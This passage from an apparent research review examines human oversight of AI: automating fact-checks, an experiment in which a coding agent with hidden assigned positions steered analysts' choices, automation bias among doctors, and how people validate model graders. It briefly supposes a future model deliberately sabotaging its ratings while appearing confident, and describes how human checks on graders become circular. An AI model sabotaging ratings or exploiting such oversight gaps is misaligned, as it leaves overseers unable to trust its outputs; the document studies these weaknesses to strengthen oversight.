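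This forecast involved no new participants. The answer key is also imperfect. The researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so the model is probably more accurate than 86.4%.

The forecast may also overrate people because the newer model can search the web. In 2024 people could search and GPT-4o could not, so they often had evidence that the model lacked. If the newer model has read the relevant pages and still rates a claim at 0.5, a person who searches for the same claim will probably find the same inconclusive pages and score less than 62%.

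Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of overlap in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They show that the benefit of assistance equals the value of the information the AI adds, minus a penalty for using it badly. In their main example, people treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. A reviewer of the water post who has read the utility's website may count the model's agreement as a second source, even though the model has only read the same website.

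Let *λ* be the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Let *h* be the amount of information the person has, *a* the amount the AI has and *k* the amount that anyone has beforehand. The amounts are *precisions*, so more information means a smaller expected error. For a task in which people estimate a quantity and the loss is the squared error, the expected losses are:

person alone = 1/(*k* + *h*)

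AI alone = 1/(*k* + *a*)

person with AI = 1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*², where *T* = *k* + *h* + *a*

The last term is the loss from the overlap, including the double counting. When *k* and *h* are both 1 and the person already knows a fifth of the AI's information, assistance beats both alternatives until the AI has about 3.1 times as much information as the person, after which the AI does better alone. If the person already knows two thirds of it, assistance makes the person worse until the AI has about 0.67 times as much information as the person, and the AI does better alone from about 1.1 times. Above an overlap of three quarters, assistance is never the best option.

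These numbers come from a stylised model of estimating a quantity, so a fact-checking desk can't use them to decide when to automate true-or-false claims. But they show that assistance can do worse than automation even when the person knows things the AI doesn't. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually do better than assistance if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the AI's advice than without it.

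Amin and colleagues also point out that overlap usually violates the assumption behind *V*(*x*). The violation was small in 2024, when people's unaided answers correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's (0.20 among false claims and 0.13 among true ones). A platform whose model and reviewers use the same search engine should measure *V* again.

### Keeping people on confident cases

If a platform automates every confident case, no reviewer sees the model's confident mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that on one task, the most accurate approach was to accept the AI's answer when the AI was confident and the person's answer when it wasn't. But the paper says a model's uncertainty can't reveal every failure, so people may need other evidence to find the rest.

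People catch some mistakes that models miss. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI was being deceptive and whether a plan was unsafe. The majority answer of three unaided raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. The raters' errors were less correlated with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). Replacing human checkers with a second model would therefore leave more errors that both models share.

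Finding those questions is much harder. Across 260 combinations of datasets and methods, the best rule for choosing between the human and AI answers scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Xu and colleagues found even less to gain. In their experiment, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining the human and AI answers added 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy. Shi and colleagues had chosen their tasks because they were difficult for models.

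Seeing the AI's answers also makes reviewers less independent, and so less useful as a check. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters who saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong in a separate test, compared with 36.7% for unaided raters. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't show causation, but it is consistent with the earlier experiments. It suggests that reviewers meant to catch the model's confident mistakes should judge the case before seeing its answer.

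Calibration is another reason to keep looking. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated their AI on labelled claims from the same database they used in the experiment, but a platform also faces rumours unlike any in its records. In the study by Shi and colleagues, confidence scores adjusted on a mixture of tasks were still off by an average of 14 to 18 percentage points within individual datasets. If a model is 90% confident about a new kind of rumour but right only 70% of the time, the rule will automate those claims even if a good fact-checker would do better. The platform may not notice the errors because nobody reviews those claims.

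Jain and colleagues add that human values change, so someone has to consult people about new situations, and that a future model might sabotage its ratings on purpose. Such a model would have good reason to appear confident. Legitimacy is another consideration. Agarwal and colleagues accept that society may want people to make the final decision in fact-checking, whatever the effect on accuracy.

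These are good reasons for people to examine some confident cases, but weaker reasons for them to review every one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, letting people decide every claim is forecast to lower accuracy by 3.7 percentage points compared with the best policy, or about one extra mistake in every 27 claims. Reviewers would also see the model's probability first, which would make it harder for them to catch its confident mistakes.

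A platform could instead automate these cases and give reviewers a random sample to check blind. About 400 such checks would measure a 90% accuracy rate to within three percentage points. The platform would need a separate sample for each subject to find those on which the model is unreliable, and it could then return those subjects to its reviewers. Sampling won't correct most individual mistakes, so people would still need a way to appeal.

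This addresses the worries about blind spots and calibration better than the worry about legitimacy. Somebody who thinks a person should answer for every public accusation of falsehood won't change their mind because of a 3.7-point loss, though they should know how large the loss is. The calculation also depends on an agreed answer key. If the post's claim had been that the city was neglecting its water supply, there would be no such key, so nobody could calculate *V*(*x*) or the accuracy of automation.

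## Experiments with professionals: deference and deciding first

Many professional decisions depend partly on judgement. Someone assessing whether a city has neglected its water supply has to decide what counts as neglect, a doctor weighs a risky operation against a slow decline, and a statistician chooses between two sound methods. A model can influence these decisions as easily as factual ones, but nobody can detect the influence by checking them against an answer key. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin designed their trial for this situation and ran it with people who analyse data professionally.

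### A coin toss and a farm programme

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a trial in which 50 analysts spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory programme for its members. The analysts had to estimate how much the programme had raised productivity and then recommend whether to expand or end it. The board wanted a gain of roughly 3–4% but hadn't defined productivity.

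The analysts therefore had to make four choices, each with two options, before they could recommend anything (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). They could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. They could compare how enrolled farms and other farms had changed over time (difference-in-differences), or compare productivity levels and adjust for other differences between the farms. They could estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more. All of these options are defensible. For example, a farm that doubles its fertiliser may harvest more per hectare but less per dollar, and neither figure is the only correct measure of its productivity.

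For each choice, and again for the final recommendation, a coin toss decided which option the analyst's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin toss, and none of them guessed.

They went with the agent's option on 86% of the four analytical choices. A breakdown appears in an article by a Chinese technology outlet, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026):

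| Choice | Options | Went with the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per dollar spent | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences, or adjusted levels | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

The flip rate was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83.

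In 38 cases, the analyst expressed a preference before the agent did. Analysts changed their minds in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them and in 6% of those where it agreed. 新智元 describes one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, then asked the agent to carry it out. The agent wrote the code but argued for changing two of the choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

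On 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, according to Cornelißen. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

The agent's view of the final recommendation had less effect. Analysts recommended expanding the programme 54% of the time when the agent favoured expansion and 36% of the time when it didn't. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points (*p* = 0.069), so a gap at least this large would arise about 7% of the time if the agent's view made no difference. The agent may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that 23-point effect was not significant either (*p* = 0.110).

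By then, however, the earlier choices had largely determined the outcome. Each could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the agent's four assigned options to predict whether an analyst would recommend expanding or ending the programme. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could ignore the agent's advice about the programme and still reach the conclusion its earlier advice had led to. A company that logged only whether its analysts accepted the agent's final recommendation would miss most of this influence.

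### Why these choices escape the definition of over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a wrong output. If both options are defensible, the agent's output is never wrong, so an analyst who accepts every suggestion has not over-relied by this definition. For the same reason, nobody can calculate relative self-reliance for this task or plant an error in it. The flip rate can still be measured, because that requires only changing the recommendation at random.

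Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) points out that decisions like the analyst's depend on the experience and values of the person who makes them. A board that hires an analyst for that experience gets less of it when the analyst defers to the AI. For a single analysis, it is still reasonable to think the deference did no harm, because the cooperative would get a competent analysis either way, and a persuasive colleague might have led the analyst to change the same choices.

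The defence is weaker when many people use the same agent because, unlike colleagues, copies of one model mostly share the same preferences. Cornelißen reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers ran it without assigned views.

If two teams analysed the programme separately without AI, and each was equally likely to pick either option on each of the four choices, they would agree on all four about 6% of the time. If both teams used an agent with the same preferences and followed it as often as the analysts in the trial did, they would agree on all four about 34% of the time. A board that commissioned the second analysis as a check could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the researchers warn about such false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

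The number of analysts who delegated their judgment is harder to establish. Switching the agent's view changed most of their choices, but good advice would do that too. The trial did not vary the quality of the agent's arguments, so it can't show how many analysts would have rejected a bad one. An analyst who heard the case for one option, asked for the case against it and then agreed was taking advice. Analysts seem to have been delegating when they took no position and asked for no alternative.

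### What the analysts wrote afterwards

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts to justify each choice without looking back at their conversations with the agent. Most recalled their choices accurately. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident in their conclusions (71 on a 100-point scale) as those who had resisted at least once (73).

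The analysts weren't necessarily hiding anything. They may have been repeating an argument that had convinced them, and they were asked why they had chosen an option, not who had suggested it. But a manager who read their answers would find sensible reasons and, in most cases, no sign of the agent. Turner, a data scientist, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

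This is awkward for any organisation that makes reviewers write down their reasons to keep them honest, because reviewers can give the model's reasons instead of their own. Lumbroso's proposed note, which records what would have changed the decision, is somewhat harder to fill in this way, because an agent that argues for one option rarely explains when the other would be better. A reviewer in a hurry could still ask it to.

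### Limits of the trial, and the case for the agent

Fifty people are enough to establish an effect of 72 points, but too few to settle whether the agent's view directly affected the final recommendation. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, which gives less protection against choosing whichever analysis produces the most striking result. The late registration matters more for the borderline findings than for the main one, since it is hard to see how the choice of analysis could have produced such a large gap if there were no real effect.

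A bigger uncertainty is how far the result applies to other work. The researchers told the agent to take a side and used a single task with synthetic data. According to 新智元, the participants had passed a test of causal inference and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. But Cornelißen notes that they were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience in data analysis. An agronomist who had seen yield per hectare mislead people before might have held out longer.

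The agent also seems to have improved the work a great deal. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. Graders who didn't know which analyses had involved the agent found serious flaws in the method or code of six of those 11 analyses and three of the 50 done with the agent. Analysts took a median of 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without it.

A difference in flaws this large would rarely arise by chance, but the 11 had chosen to work without AI. People who turn down an agent may differ from others in skill, motivation or working habits, and nobody knows how many flaws these 11 would have produced with it. Even so, an employer who saw these figures would have little reason to ban the agent. Changing how it presents choices would make more sense.

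IT之家 reports that the researchers suggested having the agent either present the strongest arguments for both options or ask for the user's view first. The trial tested neither. Two-sided explanations had a drawback in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment because ChatGPT could also argue well for a falsehood, but this should be less of a problem when both options are defensible.

Asking for the user's view first looks less promising because many analysts abandoned a preference they had already expressed. But they had volunteered those opinions in conversation, and people may hold more firmly to a judgment they were required to record.

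### Deciding first

A rule of *deciding first* requires the reviewer to record a judgment before seeing the model's. It is one of several *cognitive forcing* techniques, which aim to make people think about a case before they accept an AI's answer. In the best-known argument for these techniques, *To trust or to think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that they can reduce over-reliance. The hope is that reviewers who have already examined the evidence will use the AI's answer to update their own judgment instead of starting from the AI's.

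Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the technique with an AI that gradually broke down. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but the group consisted of 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors and 11 doctors with more experience. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer just before they heard each recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

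The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The doctors did worse than the AI while it was working well. Later they did better than the AI, but worse than the deciding-first group's unaided answers. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18.

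Deciding first did not help. In the last block, where every answer from the AI was wrong, people who had decided first were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while those who had seen the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the reversal in the last block is less certain. Each group had 24 people, whose results varied widely, and a simple comparison of the two averages in that block gives a *p*-value of about 0.09.

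The accuracy of the deciding-first group's first, unaided answers did not change significantly from block to block, so they could still tell normal sounds from abnormal ones. They lost accuracy after seeing the AI's answers. For example, if 75% of their first answers in the last block were right, they must have given up nearly a third of those right answers to end at 52%.

Giving way was not foolish, considering what they had been told about the AI. Take a doctor who is right 75% of the time and an AI that really is right 96% of the time, and suppose that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the AI is right 89% of the time:

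P(AI right, if they disagree) = (0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 0.89

The AI's advertised accuracy of 96% no longer applied. Schlicker and colleagues found that the doctors' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as good as before. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led doctors to question themselves instead of the AI.

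The doctors could have detected the malfunction by counting disagreements. In the same example, the doctor and a 96% accurate AI would disagree on about 27% of recordings. If the AI were always wrong, they would disagree whenever the doctor was right, which is 75% of the time. The deciding-first group had this evidence, but only eight of the 24 members said, when asked, that the AI had become less reliable, compared with ten of the 24 in the other group.

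Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a doctor under time pressure to detect an AI malfunction, because they can monitor many cases at once. Doctors' first judgments would be useful data for that monitoring, even if recording them did not help the patient at hand.

### Why forcing people to think may not be enough

Differences in what the studies measured can't fully explain the conflict with Buçinca and colleagues' finding. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so accepting one was always a mistake, and doctors' accuracy in that block directly measures their resistance to bad advice.

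A more plausible explanation is that deciding first corrects only the weak form of automation bias, in which people never consult the evidence, and does much less about the strong form, in which they know of contrary evidence and defer anyway. In the heart-sound experiment, both groups heard the recording before giving a final answer, so deciding first had little neglect to correct. The doctors also had no good way to settle a disagreement. They could replay the recording, but they couldn't examine the patient, and they weren't told which answer had been right. The reviewer of the water post, by contrast, could look up the latest test results.

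The experiment was also an extreme case. The AI deteriorated within 40 recordings, always in the same order, and the mismatched pictures make it unclear what caused the results in the last block. A real malfunction might be subtler or intermittent, but there is little reason to expect doctors to detect it more easily.

Neglect may be the larger problem in jobs where people can skip the evidence. Recruiters in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment put in less effort when they had a better AI. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict this, since checking is less likely to change the outcome when the adviser is usually right. A rule of deciding first would at least make recruiters judge each application before seeing the AI's assessment, but they would have to judge every one in full, including the many that the AI had assessed correctly.

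A platform can save time by requiring first judgments only on a random sample of decisions, or only on those that could do serious harm. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that regular unaided practice may also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. If so, deciding first might be worth the time even where it doesn't immediately make decisions more accurate.

### Whether expertise helps

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being given suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

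| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. These figures imply that their accuracy over the last 40 mammograms was about 71%, barely better than the suggestions' own 70%. A system in real use would make fewer mistakes, but that would give radiologists even less reason to look for them.

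Other experiments found no such protection. According to IT之家, research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the agent's influence on the 50 analysts. Experience also made no difference in the heart-sound study. Both samples were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but there is reason to expect expertise to matter less for the analysts' choices. An experienced radiologist may reject a wrong rating because it doesn't fit something visible in the image, whereas a defensible choice contains no error for an experienced analyst to find.

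In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), expertise did seem to help with an agent's real mistakes. Twenty professionals with varying knowledge of data science thought aloud while using the same agent on a hiring test from a major American company. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and they completed less as a result, so judging people only by how much they finished would have favoured those who checked least.

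### Training, explanations and accountability

Training people to expect errors doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which doctors could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six diagnostic cases and accept, change or reject them. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work, how to spot their errors and how to keep an independent judgment, according to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter. Half the doctors received suggestions without errors, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

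The newsletter correctly reports that the trained doctors still anchored on the AI's confident recommendations. The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead doctors despite training, but it can't show whether training helped, because every doctor in it had been trained. The newsletter therefore goes too far in concluding that the solution is better system design rather than better education. Skitka's experiment did include people without training, and a lesson on automation bias reduced errors of commission, though not errors of omission.

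Explaining the model's output has not been a dependable safeguard. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Their accuracy fell to 61.7% with the predictions alone and to 63.9% with explanations added, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Disclosing a model's accuracy can also backfire. Being told about the 96% gave the heart-sound doctors more reason to doubt themselves. A hospital could show accuracy on recent, independently checked cases rather than a figure from before the system went into use. The recent figure would still lag behind a sudden failure, but it would fall as mistakes accumulated.

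None of these trials varied how accountable people were for the outcome. The closest test so far is Jain and colleagues' experiment, in which a bonus for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance. Such a bonus can also be awarded only if somebody knows the right answer. A radiologist may find out a year later that they missed a tumour, but nobody will ever tell an analyst that yield per hectare was the wrong choice.

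A manager can still ask what the analyst considered. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how other choices might change the conclusions. For the farm programme, an analyst could have the agent run all 16 combinations of the four choices, then show the board which estimates fell above its threshold and which fell below.

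## Grading AI outputs: how people check model graders

An AI developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot is in a similar position to the analysts with their farm data. Both versions may write a good travel post about Hawaii, and there is no answer key for deciding which is better. But the developer faces thousands of these choices, and a model grader makes nearly all of them.

### How a model grader works

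Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described the basic method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and published the instructions they gave the grader. The grader receives a user's question, an AI system's answer and a *rubric*, which describes what a good answer looks like. In their rubric, they told GPT-4 to consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, write a short explanation, and then give a score from 1 to 10 in a fixed format so that an ordinary program could extract the number. In another version, the grader sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie.

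Their test, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Testing every pair of six chatbots on each question and follow-up takes 2,400 comparisons, and adding a seventh takes another 960. The researchers recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. Repeating that for every new version of a chatbot would be slow and expensive, whereas a developer can rerun a grader at any time.

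Model graders also make mistakes. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 stuck to its choice only 65% of the time. Wrong answers could also mislead it. It once endorsed a total of $295 for some books, although it calculated the correct total, $280, when asked the question separately. In 20 trials with maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced this to six. When it first solved the problem separately, without seeing the chatbots' answers, and then used that solution as a reference for grading, the number fell to three. Deciding first worked well for the model grading maths, although it had done little for the doctors listening to heart sounds.

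People still write or approve the rubric, and they look at grades that someone has disputed or a program has flagged. They also grade a *validation sample*, a small set of answers that the developer uses to measure how often the grader agrees with people. If they check 100 grades out of 10,000, the other 9,900 stand unless the developer changes the grader because of the results. Correcting a single score therefore matters little. People's grades are useful mainly as evidence for deciding whether to trust the grader.

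### When the grader's verdict gets into the answer key

This evidence becomes circular if people see the model's grade before they decide on their own. In MT-Bench, people voted first, but if their vote differed from GPT-4's, they then saw GPT-4's explanation. They called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

Some of those changes may have been improvements. In one example, a user asked for headlines about bio-energy that dealt carefully with the ethical dilemmas. GPT-4 pointed out that one chatbot's headlines ignored the ethics, which a hurried voter could easily have missed. But even a better vote can be useless for testing GPT-4 if GPT-4 helped to produce it.

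Suppose people and a grader agree on 700 of 1,000 items. The people then read the grader's reasoning on the other 300 and switch on 34% of them, or 102 items. If *A* is the original agreement and *w* is the share of disagreements on which people switch, then:

measured agreement = *A* + *w*(1 − *A*) = 0.70 + 0.34 × 0.30 = 0.80

The grader's measured agreement has risen by ten percentage points, although the grader itself hasn't improved. A developer who requires 80% agreement before using a grader would now accept this one. If people switched at the same rate for a grader that picked winners at random, its measured agreement would rise from 50% to 67%. They would probably resist a random grader more often, but a capable model can write a plausible case for either of two decent answers.

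Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of the votes in which neither called a tie, compared with 81% agreement between two people. They don't say whether these figures include votes that people changed after reading GPT-4's reasoning. If they do, and people switched at the same rate on these votes, agreement with GPT-4 would have been about 77% before anyone read its reasoning. Agreement between people would probably have been lower too, since people who switch to GPT-4's answers are more likely to agree with each other.

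The experiment also can't show why people switched, because only those who disagreed with GPT-4 saw an argument against their vote. The researchers could have shown the people who agreed with GPT-4 an equally well-written argument for the other answer. If a third of them had also switched, the 34% would measure how persuadable people are and would not be evidence about GPT-4's judgment. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping both votes, using the first to test the grader and the second, if it seems better, as training data.

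### When people see the labels from the start

Many annotation tools don't collect a first vote. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect with 410 online workers. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five workers tagged each excerpt with any of 20 themes that applied, such as mistrust or the influence of family, and a tag counted if at least three workers chose it.

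One group worked without help. A second saw GPT-4's choices listed as "Suggested tags", a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw the suggestions already highlighted on the form. The three groups that saw suggestions were free to ignore them.

When people hadn't seen GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the tags it had proposed. When they had seen them, the majority chose 81–87%, depending on the display. This changed GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses tags or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against the unaided tags and 0.79 against tags from people who had seen its suggestions as a list. A second model, Llama, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people saw its own suggestions.

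Taking a majority vote, the usual safeguard, doesn't help here because everyone sees the same suggestion, and it can even magnify the effect. If a suggestion raises each person's chance of choosing a tag from 45% to 65%, the chance that at least three out of five choose it rises from 41% to 76%. High agreement among annotators, which researchers normally take as a sign of reliable labels, is also misleading. All five people endorsed 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked unaided, but 38% when the tags were already highlighted.

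The change would matter to anyone who wanted to know what New Yorkers had said. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data. Workers who saw the list of suggestions found 19, which turned the rarest personal motivation into one of the most common.

Workers who saw the suggestions took longer, partly because they also had to rate them. The suggestions made workers more confident that they understood the task. These workers failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the unaided group, so inattention is not an obvious explanation.

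GPT-4 may have understood some excerpts better than the online crud workers did. The task was vague and the workers often disagreed with one another, so specialists might have resisted the model's suggestions longer. But a developer who has only the assisted labels can't tell whether the model was right, because the labels would look much the same either way. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody recommends testing a model on labels it has influenced, but they expect it to happen anyway as more systems have people approve a model's output.

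### Criteria that change during grading

Hiding the grader's output from people throughout would have a drawback, because many people don't know exactly what they want until they see what a model writes. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine professionals build graders for a model that extracted the names of well-known people and things from tweets. The researchers' tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria, wrote several possible graders for each one, and kept whichever best matched the person's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

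The participants kept changing their standards as they graded, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

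A validation sample is harder to interpret when people change their grading rules as they go. If a person tightens a rule after 20 answers, a grader that follows the new rule will seem wrong about some of the first 20. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. Agreement with such labels partly measures how well the grader reproduces opinions the person no longer holds.

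The study also supports letting a model suggest criteria to the people who write the rubric. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, and one said they cured "writer's block", but people still had to choose among them. In a separate test on product descriptions, Shankar and colleagues compared four checks based on criteria a person had selected with nine produced by an automatic system. The four caught 73% of the bad descriptions and the nine caught 49%, while each set wrongly failed 39% of the good ones.

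But the participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule did so after seeing what the model usually produced. They may have realised that the rule was too strict, or they may have let the model's usual output lower their standard. A developer can limit this risk by separating work on the rubric from the grading itself. People could work out the rubric using one batch of answers and any comments from the grader, then freeze its wording and grade a fresh batch without seeing the grader's verdicts. The developer would have to repeat this when a new model starts making new kinds of mistakes.

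### When people need help to grade at all

Blind grading works only if people can judge the answers unaided, which gets harder as the answers get more specialised. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how non-experts judge difficult questions with an AI's help. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each had two possible answers, and the AI was right on 75% of the questions.

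In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with a language model. Their accuracy rose to 71%, still significantly below the model's. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Their overall accuracy was not significantly different from that of the others, but they did better on questions the model got wrong.

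The second study gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The researchers had told them that the answers were usually, but not always, right. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. The two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time, about as often as if they had copied GPT-4's answers, though the research cost at least $17.50 per question.

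After doing their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer than when they had first read it. This happened even when the answer was wrong, and even in the part of the study that paid them a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what you already believe. GPT-4's longer explanations contained many true statements, and someone who verified a few of them could easily have come to trust the conclusion too. The freelancers did look at outside evidence, unlike a reviewer who never opens the links.

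Alternatively, the web pages may have been hard for a layperson to understand. Testing this would require many people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer, and the study had only ten. They were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%.

If unaided people really are about as accurate as those with help, their judgments are worth more for validation because their mistakes are their own. Take a person who is right 73% of the time and a grader that is right 75% of the time, and suppose their errors are independent. On questions with two answers, they will agree about 62% of the time:

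P(agree) = 0.73 × 0.75 + 0.27 × 0.25 = 0.615

We should expect two fairly good judges of hard questions to agree on only about 62% of items, and their disagreements show which items to send to an expert. A developer might still be disappointed by that figure and prefer the much higher one that would result from showing people the grader's answer first.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment, in which people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Many participants may have done well by answering the questions they already knew and copying the model's answers to the rest. This strategy helps less as models' knowledge covers more of what people know, and it doesn't require anyone to notice a flaw in the model's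 reasoning.

### Whether graders match experts

Using experts avoids some of these problems, and model graders often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts and several model graders marked answers to 101 tasks against detailed criteria. Cohen's *kappa*, the usual measure of such agreement, is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.60 between OpenAI's o4-mini and the experts, and was 0.59 between the two experts. *PRBench*'s description of this comparison doesn't state whether the experts marked the answers before seeing any model's marks.

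*GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand the social behaviour of groups, reports a check in which experts scored 100 responses without seeing the graders' scores. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts'. With a sample of 100, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.66 to 0.83. Correlation also doesn't show whether a grader is too generous. A grader that raised all its scores by 15 points would have the same correlation with the experts, but would pass many answers that they would fail.

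Comparing a grader's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other can make the grader look better than it is. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is 33%. A grader that votes A agrees with two of the three people, or 67%, even though two of the people voted the same way. A fairer test measures how often the grader and an individual person each agree with the same group of other people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) made this comparison on three software-engineering benchmarks and reported that the best graders scored below the human reference overall. GPT-4's apparent lead on items that people disagreed about also shrank.

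*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* recommends keeping human review for these contested items. They are hard to find because a developer learns that people disagree about an answer only after several people have graded it. Disagreement among model graders is easier to measure, but model graders can share a preference that experts don't.

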